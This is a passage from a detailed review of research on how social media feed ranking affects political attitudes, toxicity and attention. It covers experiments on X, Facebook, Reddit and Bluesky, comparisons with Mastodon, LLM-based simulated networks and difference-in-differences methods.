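No one in the study switched ranking on and then off again, so the experiment did not observe whether opinions changed by ranking stay changed without it. Users new to ranking were still assigned to it when they answered the second survey. Some accounts nevertheless describe persistence as a observed result. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says the effects last "even after users return to a chronological feed", and T-invariant calls the shift irreversible. Persistence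 is instead inferred from a different group, the regular users of ranking, who showed no change after seven weeks without it. Zhuravskaya says she can't claim to know how long the effect lasts.

The inference is reasonable, and it weakens one reading of the Facebook study. Before 2026, many people took the lack of change among users who lost their ranked feed as evidence that ranking had no political influence. On X, switching ranking off also produced no change in attitudes, even though switching it on had changed other users' opinions. A null result from switching ranking off therefore can't show that ranking never mattered.

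It is unclear whether persistence mattered on Facebook. The best-known null result there is on affective polarization, which didn't change on X either, whether the ranking was switched on or off. If adding ranking doesn't change people's feelings about the other party, persistence isn't needed to explain why removing it doesn't either. At most, persistence could account for the null results on Facebook users' views about issues, and even there the Facebook researchers looked mainly at how far apart the parties were, whereas the X index measures how far right people's opinions were.

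Facebook's ranking also may not have pushed people in any particular direction. In 2020 it raised the share of posts from both political sides, while X's ranking in 2023 raised the share of conservative posts much more than that of liberal ones. Facebook users' feeds also depended heavily on friends, whom people don't usually choose for their politics, so a few months of ranking would probably change a Facebook friend list less than an X follow list. No one has published Facebook follow lists from before and after ranking that could test this.

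Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that took people off Facebook. If ranking influences people through the accounts they follow, leaving the platform should have a larger effect than reordering posts, because it also cuts off those accounts. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, which fits this explanation well. The 2020 results fit only loosely, because leaving lowered reported support for Trump relative to his opponent, but the effect missed the preregistered threshold and political divides didn't narrow. Leaving also cuts people off from friends, groups and advertising, and losing any of these might have caused the 2018 effect.

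Even if opinions persist, the follow list may not be the reason. Someone who becomes convinced that an investigation is unfair can go on believing it after the posts stop, whether or not they followed new accounts. The experiment randomized feeds and not follows, so it can't separate the effect of new follows from the persistence of the belief itself. A longer experiment could do so by switching ranking on for seven weeks, then returning everyone to the chronological feed and restoring the original follow lists for a random half. If only that half drifts back toward its old opinions, the new follows were sustaining the change.

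Both experiments also moved individuals between feeds on a network where most people still had ranking. Pisani and colleagues compared their simulation of Italian Twitter with the X result for this reason. They found that audiences overlapped more under a chronological feed. This is a change in the network as a whole, which can't be measured by asking individuals how they feel, so the two findings don't conflict.

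## Changing what the ranking optimizes

Critics of ranked feeds often object specifically to the objective of raising engagement. The Facebook and X experiments can't isolate the effect of that objective because they removed the whole ranking. This also takes away personalization, posts from unfollowed accounts and the platform's safeguards, and it may reduce the time people spend on the platform.

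Keeping a ranked feed but changing what it favors comes closer. A platform can do this by editing a weight. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier blamed much of the ragebait in people's feeds on the model's prediction of replies, since angry replies also count as replies. He wrote that in July X had made that prediction count 15 times as much for posts by friends. Outsiders can't edit X's weights, but they can change the feed after X has produced it.

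### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the site sends the browser a batch of posts that its ranking has already picked and ordered. A browser extension can intercept the batch before it appears on the screen and send the text to the researchers' server. A language model there scores each post for a quality such as hostility toward a political party, and the server returns the posts in a new order. Stanford University (2025) points out that this works without the platform's direct cooperation, so the platform can't rule out a design, as Meta did in 2020 when academics wanted to invent new kinds of feed.

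Scoring takes time, and people may use a slow feed less, so researchers give the control group the same extension and delay but return its posts in the original order. Participants see an ordinary-looking feed and, unlike those in the 2023 X experiment, don't know which group they are in.

### Ten days with more or less hostility on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans who used X. The study ran in July and August 2024, when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race.

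A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. For the first three days the extension did not change anyone's feed, and hostile posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw.

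For the next seven days the researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one, with 727 people, and inserted extra hostile posts in the other, with 529. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they "didn't remove anything", and users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough. But the inserted posts came from other participants' feeds, so X had not necessarily picked them for the people who saw them.

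The table gives each treated group's difference from its control group, on scales from 0 to 100, with 95 percent intervals for warmth.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
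| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for the later survey nearly reach zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because different people took part in each and feelings moved in the predicted direction both times. Combining the two results with equal weight gives a P value of about 0.003. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. Guesswork by participants is unlikely to explain the results, since 74 percent said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

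The two estimated effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, although moving posts down changed exposure about four times as much as adding them did. A little extra hostility may do as much harm as removing nearly all of it does good. But the data are also consistent with effects proportional to the change in exposure, since true effects of +2 and −0.5 degrees would both fall within their intervals.

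A more serious question is whether the effect came from showing people less hostility or just less politics. About a third of the political posts were hostile, so moving them down probably reduced how much political content people saw overall. A comparison group in which the extension demoted the same number of ordinary political posts would have answered this question.

The evidence on engagement also changed between versions of the study. Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2024 that neither treatment measurably affected time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people spent less time on X when hostile posts were moved down.

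### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The ten-day experiment was short and covered only X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 American participants. A computer assigned each person to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group of 2,729 people who saw the platforms' own ranking. Three of the alternatives won a competition among research teams, and the organizers chose the other two.

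- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities thought to bridge divides, such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning. The scores came from Google Jigsaw, which also helped fund the study.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same scores but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and the like.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a Democrat rejecting a typically liberal position.
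- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user had been seeing, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The Downrank Toxic version has the simplest formula:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

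Here "manipulation" stands for a group of scores that includes fearmongering and stereotyping. Suppose the complaint about parking charges from the earlier example scores 0.30 for bridging, 0.40 for manipulation and 0.20 for toxicity, while the holiday photo's caption scores 0.25 for bridging and 0 for the other two (all invented). Uprank Bridging puts the complaint first because it has the higher bridging score. With the penalties for manipulation and toxicity, the complaint's score drops to zero and the photo comes first. In the real feeds, both rankings moved posts by an average of about 30 percent of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

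The next table gives effects on attitudes and experience in standard deviations (SD) and effects on active time in minutes per day. A dagger marks P below 0.05.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
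| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The pooled comparison is the main result because the researchers registered it in advance. Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD (95 percent interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The polarization index combines how warmly people rate each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party.

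On the 100-degree scale alone, the gap between the two ratings narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This is the easiest figure to picture but not the best supported, with a P value of about 0.06. It also isn't directly comparable to the 2 degrees in the X experiment, which measured only warmth toward the other party. In the longer study, about half of the narrowing came from people growing slightly warmer toward the other party, and the rest from growing slightly cooler toward their own.

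The interventions had no measurable effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which was designed to inform people, did not improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines. The researchers report a small rise in general trust in other people, a secondary outcome.

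With so many outcomes, one might pass the usual threshold by luck. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) listed affective polarization fourth among the primary outcomes when the study was registered. Its P value of about 0.02 would not pass a strict correction for eight tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006, but the decline in reported experience would, at about 0.002. So the survey evidence that these rankings made social media slightly worse to use is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. The polarization result is still more believable than its P value alone suggests, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, all five estimates point the same way, and the earlier experiment on X found something similar.

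The experience index is based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the decline. Both put posts from unfamiliar sources into the feed, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts the user might have enjoyed. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the researchers had no real chance to test the rankings on users and refine them first, as a company would.

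### Which ranking worked

Of the five rankings, only Add News and the Downrank Toxic version reduced polarization significantly on their own, but the study was too small to show whether they work better than the other three. By the same reasoning as the sample-size formula for the Facebook experiment, the study could reliably detect a single ranking's effect only if it was about 0.05 SD or larger. None of the estimates is that large, so the two significant estimates are probably larger than the true effects.

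An experiment by Levy, described in *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, gives some outside support for Add News. It nudged Facebook users to like and follow political news accounts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that the version with outlets from the other political side reduced polarization by 0.03 SD, close to the new estimate of 0.044.

For a platform, the Downrank Toxic ranking looks like the better candidate for a second trial. It didn't measurably worsen people's experience, and on X it raised active time by almost half a minute a day, from a base of about three minutes. On Facebook and Reddit, however, time fell. The researchers don't know why the platforms differ. Some people may have moved a little of their time from Facebook to X, since Facebook use barely changed among participants who had not used X before the treatment began.

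The pooled rise of 0.32 minutes on X, which the study's abstract highlights, seems to describe only part of the experiment. The pooled time estimates match those for the two Jigsaw rankings alone to within 0.001 of a minute on every platform, although Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who joined at the same time and were equally far into their treatment on the same date. The control group's treatment period was counted from early September, when the two Jigsaw rankings also began. The other three rankings began in October, so most of their users would have had no matching controls. A plain average of the five separate estimates gives a rise on X of 0.13 minutes, or eight seconds, a day.

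That still supports a modest version of the researchers' conclusion. Some changes to X's ranking can reduce hostility without reducing the attention X receives, which suggests that its engagement ranking could have held attention better. This doesn't show that rankings of this type generally increase use of X.

Researchers also have to check whether a ranking promotes the quality it is supposed to promote. The team dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly picked out long comments, and dropped others, including one for profanity, because they often flagged constructive posts. Diverse Approval depends on a language model's judgments of what both parties would value, which nobody systematically checked. Its small effect on polarization may mean that the objective is poor, or that the scores measured it badly.

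Different objectives may also bring different benefits. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which a bridging ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and a ranking designed to improve collective judgment made people's factual answers more accurate.

### Desktop users, dropout and the platform's own selection

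The extension left feeds on phones unchanged. The challenge's researchers accepted people who did at least 30 percent of their social media reading on a computer, so some participants may have seen most posts in unaltered feeds. Before the treatment, half of the people with data for X spent less than 13 seconds a day on X from a computer. An average that includes them is weak evidence of how a new ranking would affect a heavy user.

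Participants were also unusually willing to take part. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and fewer than 4 percent of them ended up in the sample. Of the people in the sample, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the researchers counted only those who kept it for at least a week. Excluding the others doesn't compromise the randomization, because everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have influenced who left that early. The later losses matter more. Only 53 percent of the 9,386 participants answered either follow-up survey, so the results on attitudes come from about 5,000 people. The response rate was almost identical in the treated and control groups, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of each.

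The six months in the study's headline figures cover the whole data collection period, not how long the rankings had been running when people reported their attitudes. The follow-up surveys took place in the week before the November election and in mid-January, and the published estimate averages the two. By the first survey, three of the rankings had been running for less than a month on X and Reddit and for about a week on Facebook. By the second, participants had used the new rankings for three to four months. The researchers suspect that they captured the lasting effect, since users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Separate estimates for November and January would test this better.

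Most importantly, both studies applied their changes on top of the platforms' own engagement rankings. The two Jigsaw rankings could only reorder the 45 or 50 posts that each platform had already picked, so they could not show a thoughtful post that X had ranked 500th. The other three rankings could add new posts, but only from lists of sources that the researchers had drawn up. Both Jigsaw rankings also lost some of the personalization they were supposed to preserve, because within each batch a post's score was the same for every user. The ten-day experiment on X changed less of the platform's order because it moved only hostile posts. Neither study shows what a feed would look like if the platform trained its whole system, from the search for candidate posts onward, for a different objective. Some of the challenge's researchers are now building open-source recommendation software for Bluesky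 and related apps, which could let them test this.

### From a small average to a whole platform

In the challenge's sample, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other averaged 40 degrees, with a standard deviation of 35. If gaps follow a bell curve and a new ranking narrows everyone's by 1.5 degrees, the share of people with a gap above 80 degrees falls from 13.0 to 12.1 percent, or by almost 900,000 people in every 100 million. A campaign that relied on individual conversations could not easily reach that many people.

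The researchers compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, at 0.6 degrees a year. This comparison makes the effect look more certain than it is, because the interval for the estimate runs from slightly below zero to 3 degrees. Empathy and support for violence also didn't change in the study, so a slightly less polarized country might behave much as before.

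The effect could be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. The ranking would then reach people's phones, and users who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts with others. Politicians and journalists would adapt too, although they might learn to write posts that score well on the classifier rather than posts that are fair, for example by putting an attack inside a personal story. Users who found the new feed worse might also move to a platform that still ranks for engagement.

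*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Neither experiment tested this claim. The challenge's last survey took place while its new rankings were still in use, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after theirs ended.

The platform's model would also adapt. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a campaign on a video platform changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos shown to the average user each day. Total use still rose by about 2 percent that week, and use at night by nearly 15 percent, because the recommender adapted to people's reactions. The models at X, Facebook and Reddit presumably also learned from how participants used their re-ranked feeds, so the measured effects may already include some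 adaptation. But those models learned mostly from hundreds of millions of other people whose feeds had not changed. If everyone had the new ranking, the models would learn from everyone's reactions to it, and the results from 9,386 people can't show whether that would strengthen or undo the effect.

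## Comparing Mastodon and Bluesky with centrally ranked networks

When an experiment re-ranks the feeds of only a few thousand people, people who post have almost no reason to change what they write. To learn what people post when no company ranks everyone's feed for engagement, researchers have to study a whole network that works that way. Mastodon and Bluesky are similar enough to X to be compared with it.

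### Independent servers and feeds that users pick

Mastodon, which launched in 2016, is a social network made up of many servers. Anyone can run one, with its own members and rules. When a user on one server follows someone on another, the user's server fetches that person's posts. The servers exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub, which some other social networks also use. All the servers that use ActivityPub form a larger network called the fediverse.

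A Mastodon user's home timeline shows posts that the accounts they follow have written or boosted (Mastodon's word for retweeted). Two other timelines show posts from the user's own server and posts that the server has fetched from elsewhere. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) explains that posts appear in chronological order without a recommendation algorithm, and that each server sets its own moderation policy.

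Bluesky has its own protocol and looks more like Twitter. It opened to the public in February 2024 with three million users and had 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). It has a newest-first feed of followed accounts and a ranked feed called Discover, and anyone can write a custom feed for others to use. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* reports roughly 40,000 custom feeds by 18,000 creators. Mastodon is therefore close to a network without ranking, while Bluesky has many rankings, none of which every user sees.

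If ranking for engagement changes what authors write, posts on Mastodon and Bluesky should differ from posts on X. But these networks also differ from X in who joined, how large people's audiences are, how moderation works and what people go there to talk about. Any of these could produce the same difference in posts.

### The same people on Twitter and Mastodon

One way to deal with differences between users is to follow the same people on both networks. Zia, He and colleagues (2023) did this in *Flocking to Mastodon*, around the time of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. They searched tweets and Twitter profiles for Mastodon addresses and matched 136,009 people to their accounts on both networks. They collected these people's posts from October and November and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful it is. They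 counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

| | Twitter | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 16.2 million | 5.7 million |
| Toxic share of all posts | 5.49% | 2.80% |
| Toxic share of the average user's posts | 4.02% | 2.07% |
| Median followers | 744 | 38 |
| Median age of account | 11.5 years | 35 days |

The same people posted toxic messages about half as often on Mastodon as on Twitter, so the gap exists not only because Mastodon attracts politer people. But most of them had kept using Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) reports that 99.14 percent of people in a similar sample stayed active on Twitter after registering with Mastodon. People with two accounts can choose where to put each post, and on average only 1.53 percent of a user's Mastodon posts were identical to one of their tweets. Their tweets covered entertainment, celebrities and politics, while their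 Mastodon posts were mostly about the fediverse and the migration itself. Someone who argues about elections on Twitter and asks about server settings on Mastodon will look more polite on Mastodon, however the two platforms order their feeds.

Audience size matters too, because a person with 38 followers gets fewer hostile replies to answer than a person with 744. About 2,200 of the migrants already had more followers on Mastodon than on Twitter, and comparing their posts on the two networks would be a fairer test. Mastodon also lacked Twitter's quote tweet, a design feature unrelated to ranking that lets people repost a message with a comment and makes it easy to mock someone.

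The effects of moderation are harder to separate from those of ranking, and one comparison found more toxic posts on the chronological network. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) reports that Mastodon users' posts were on average more toxic than those of users on Threads, Meta's rival to X, which has a ranked feed and central moderation. Both averages were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think Mastodon's lack of central moderation and looser content rules are likely reasons. If so, moderation can affect toxicity more than ranking does.

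*Comparing User Activity on X and Mastodon* (2025) found many posts on Japanese Twitter written for marketing campaigns run by the convenience-store chains Seven-Eleven and Lawson. Such campaigns were absent from the two Mastodon servers in the study, one mostly about daily life, family and politics, and the other about illustration. Network size probably explains this difference better than ranking does, because a company has little reason to run a campaign where it has few customers.

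The people who stay on a new network are also unusual. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) reports that academics who left X for Bluesky were more active afterwards if they found more of their old contacts there on the first day. A study that begins a year after a migration therefore mostly covers people whose friends came too. In Zia and colleagues' sample, only about 6 percent of the accounts a migrant followed on Twitter had moved to Mastodon.

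### News links on seven networks

Comparing posts by the same author within each network avoids some of these problems. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn and three networks popular with conservatives (Truth Social, Gab and GETTR). The researchers used combined ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics to measure each site's quality. They asked whether an author's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than the same author's links to higher-quality ones.

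On all seven networks, links to lower-quality sites got more engagement than links the same person posted to higher-quality sites. The difference between the lowest-quality and highest-quality sites was about 7 percent. The association was particularly strong on Mastodon, where no algorithm could have been promoting the links. On X, the only network with view counts, lower-quality links also got more views, but the association with views was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that readers' preferences may simply be the cause.

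This is good evidence that low-quality news can do well without an engagement ranking. It is weaker evidence of how much a ranking adds, because the size of the effect on each network also depends on its readers. The pattern also came more from weak results for well-known outlets such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal than from strong results for low-quality ones. People may share stories from well-known outlets routinely, but share stories from obscure sites only when they feel strongly about them. High-quality sources still got far more engagement in total, because people linked to them much more often.

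The networks were strongly sorted by politics. News tended to get more engagement on networks where most of the news shared its political leaning, with a correlation of 0.78 across the seven networks. A correlation based on seven networks is imprecise, but this one is evidence against the idea that social media favors the right everywhere. Average news quality was lower on networks where the news was more conservative (a correlation of −0.93). Mosleh and colleagues use the term "echo platforms" for networks that fill up with like-minded people. This can happen without ranking, since people can sort themselves by choosing which app to install.

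*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) gives another reason not to attribute a network's politics to its feeds. Left-leaning users on Bluesky were more toxic than centrist or right-leaning ones, which the researchers think may be because there were more of them. The result might be reversed on a network with a conservative majority.

### Random assignment on Bluesky

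Bluesky's custom feeds also let researchers compare feeds within one network. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts for engagement, imitating the big platforms. The third demoted the accounts that engagement ranking usually promotes most, regardless of what they posted.

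After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3 percent more political posts than people with the chronological one. The engagement group also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. People with the third feed saw less toxic and political material than the engagement group and said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

Everyone in this experiment used the same network under the same moderation, so neither migration nor culture can explain the differences. However, the researchers used their own engagement ranking, which may differ from X's or Facebook's in important ways. Like the other experiments on individual readers, this one doesn't measure how ranking affects authors.

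The engagement feed did not make people interact more with toxic posts, and hardly anyone in the study interacted with them. Brady concludes that small groups produce most of the extreme content and most of the reactions to it. If he is right, a ranking could greatly change the supply of posts by encouraging a few prolific authors, even if most users posted as before.

### Identical posts in custom feeds

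Supporters of user-chosen algorithms hope that many independent feeds will spread attention more fairly than one central ranking. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, the comparison of identical posts mentioned earlier, Yipeng Wang and Mohit Singhal test part of this idea. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 Bluesky feeds about every ten minutes. In 250 of those feeds, they found 64,853 sets in which different authors had posted the same words within two hours of each other.

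In 33 percent of the sets, the feed returned one copy and left out another. On average, the better-placed copy got 66 percent of its set's total exposure, which Wang and Singhal estimated from position in the list. None of the 304 features they tested, such as images and the number of hashtags, explained the gaps.

An author's history with the feed predicted how high their posts ranked. Wang and Singhal gave each post a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so a post in first place gets 1, a post in tenth place gets 0.1 and a missing post gets 0. Posts by authors whom the feed had not returned before in the researchers' records scored 0.061 lower, about the difference between sixteenth place and not appearing. Even when a newcomer had more followers than a competing author the feed had already shown, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74 percent of the time.

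This looks like the loop that critics find in central rankings, in which past exposure brings more exposure. Part of it may instead arise because some custom feeds show only accounts that their creator has approved. An author outside the list would never appear, and so would always count as new, while a listed author with the same text would get in. Wang and Singhal could check that a post was recent enough for a feed, but they couldn't see how most of the feeds worked, so they couldn't check that its author was eligible. A feed may also drop a second copy to avoid repetition, although the newcomers' disadvantage remained, at 0.049, after the researchers controlled for which copy came first.

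The duplicates are also unusual posts, mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, often from pairs of accounts that publish the same things. The 33 percent therefore applies to this kind of post and doesn't estimate how often custom feeds treat authors unfairly. It still shows a limit to what choosing a feed can do, because subscribers can leave if they dislike what a feed shows them but can't see which posts it left out or why. Some newer tools try to fix this. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets users inspect and change its ranking.

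### Whether ranking changes what people post

Clementson argues that ranking gradually changes the supply of posts because authors learn which kinds spread. This argument depends on three claims: that networks reward some kinds of posts over others, that authors respond to those rewards, and that ranking is responsible for the rewards. The evidence is good for the first claim, reasonable for the second and weak for the third.

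Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, measured which qualities of posts earn engagement on X, Bluesky and Mastodon. He trained language models to predict, from a post's text alone, how much more engagement it would get than expected from its author's audience and the time of posting. He then looked at which qualities raised the prediction.

- On X, insults, attacks on people's identity and other toxic language brought more reposts, while respect, reasoning and nuance brought fewer.
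- On Bluesky, neutral posts with little emotion got more reposts.
- On Mastodon, reasoning, nuance and compassion brought more boosts, and contentious language brought smaller gains.

Likes were more similar across the three networks and went to personal, positive and friendly posts. Toxic posts also earned some reward on all three, within limits.

Törnberg also had political posts rewritten to raise their predicted engagement. Predicted engagement rose much more when the rewrites did not have to preserve the original facts, but those rewrites also used more moral and emotional language and were less civil. An author who cared only about reach on these networks would have a reason to write the same way.

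Törnberg cites studies of online creators and newsrooms as evidence that authors respond to feedback. Creators watch their numbers, guess at the platform's rules and copy what succeeds, while newsrooms with audience dashboards come to judge stories partly by traffic. Munger considers audience feedback to producers by far the largest effect of social media. These observations make adaptation very plausible, but they don't measure how much of today's political hostility comes from it.

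The effect of ranking itself is the hardest to establish, because X differs from Mastodon in its audience as well as its algorithm, and Törnberg says his method doesn't identify causes. His results on views don't fit well with a simple version of Clementson's argument, in which X's ranking rewards hostile authors mainly by showing their posts to more people. If it did, hostility should have raised views, but on X, analytical posts tended to get more views than openly antagonistic ones, although antagonistic posts did well in reposts. The argument could still hold if the ranking shows hostile posts to the people most likely to repost them, which would increase reposts without increasing views, or if authors care more about reposts than about views.

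Twitter users were half as toxic on Mastodon, which also fits Clementson's argument, but they had been there for about five weeks and were mostly discussing Mastodon. In a better test, a platform would give randomly chosen authors a little extra reach whenever they posted something calm and reasoned, then check months later whether they wrote more such posts than other authors. Because the audience would be the same for both groups, a difference would show that authors respond to what the ranking rewards.

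### Simulated networks without ranking

Some researchers doubt that ranking is the root cause of social media's problems. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small social network to see which problems would appear on their own. It had 500 users, each simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini with a profile drawn from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

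The users soon split by party. The simulation's average E–I index, which is the share of follows that cross group lines minus the share within a group, was −0.84, meaning that about 92 percent of follows stayed within the same political group. The top 10 percent of users held 75 to 80 percent of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11.

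Larooij and Törnberg explain the pattern through reposts. Users repost what provokes them, and their followers find new accounts through the reposts and follow some of them, which gives those accounts a larger audience for their next post. The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic model doesn't quite support this, because half of every user's ten-post timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, and selecting posts by popularity is a simple engagement ranking.

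The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test. The table compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all users or posts get the same amount and close to 1 if one gets everything.

| | Popular posts by strangers | Newest posts by strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
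| Reposts of the most-reposted post | 243 | 57 |

In the simulation, removing the ranking greatly reduced the concentration of attention, though a good deal remained. It did not reduce political sorting, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. These results support the claim that sorting can occur without a ranking, but suggest that ranking causes much of the concentration.

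Even the drop in concentration may not carry over to Mastodon. The simulated chronological feed gave every user five new posts by strangers, regardless of who wrote them, which spreads attention widely. Mastodon's home timeline shows a stranger's post only if someone the user follows has boosted it, so well-connected authors keep more of their advantage.

The language model may account for some of the sorting. A model simulating a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, since real people also follow accounts for nonpolitical reasons. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they could share the first model's stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn that such simulations are hard to check against reality. Small design choices can also affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations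 Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that in a different simulation, lengthening each feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions within the same group from 54.2 to 56.8 percent. That change is too small to undermine a figure like 92 percent, but it could easily obscure a correlation of 0.11.

*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) uses a simpler model, without a language model. Its simulated users have no preference for like-minded company and leave a community only when nearly everyone around them disagrees with them. Each departure leaves the remaining minority more isolated, so more of them leave, and mixed communities end up almost uniform. Under some conditions, personalized feeds reduced this sorting because users who saw more posts they agreed with were less likely to leave.

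The same process may be happening between real networks. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) links the surge in follows on Bluesky partly to people leaving X after the US election of November 2024. If most of those people were liberals, their departure made both networks more uniform without either one changing its feed. But some may have left because of what X's ranking was showing them. In a comparison of the two networks, that effect of ranking would then look like a difference between their users.

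## Using product launches and laws as natural experiments

Comparing Mastodon with X can't separate the effect of the feed from differences between their users. When a company switches its whole network to a ranked feed, or a law requires it to offer an alternative, the feed changes while the users mostly stay the same. Authors also have a reason to adapt to the change, because it reaches most of their audience. But nobody assigned the change at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

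### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a law makes a chronological feed the default in one country at the start of February, while a neighboring country changes nothing. The table gives invented figures for the average minutes per day people spend on the app.

| | November | December | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new law | 60 | 62 | 64 | 55 |
| Neighbor | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |

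Comparing the two countries in February gives an effect of −1 minute, but people in the first country used the app more to begin with. Comparing January with February in the first country gives −9 minutes, but use was already rising. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting the neighbor's change from the first country's:

effect = (55 − 64) − (56 − 54) = −11 minutes

The two countries can start at different levels of use. The method assumes only that use would have changed by the same amount in both without the law, an assumption statisticians call parallel trends.

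Researchers can't observe what use would have been in February without the law, but they can check whether use changed by the same amount in both countries before the law took effect. From November to January, use rose by 4 minutes in both, so the same calculation correctly gives an effect of zero for those months. If use in the neighboring country had stayed at 50 minutes all winter, the calculation would have given an effect of +4 minutes before the law existed, and its estimate for February would also be unreliable.

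Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel. An election or a long power cut in February could change use in one country only. Data on ten million users doesn't help with this, because there are still only two countries. If the gap between them normally changes by 3 minutes from month to month, an estimated effect of 2 minutes could easily be ordinary variation. Researchers can measure that variation by repeating the calculation for months and pairs of countries in which no law changed.

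### Twitter's switch in 2016

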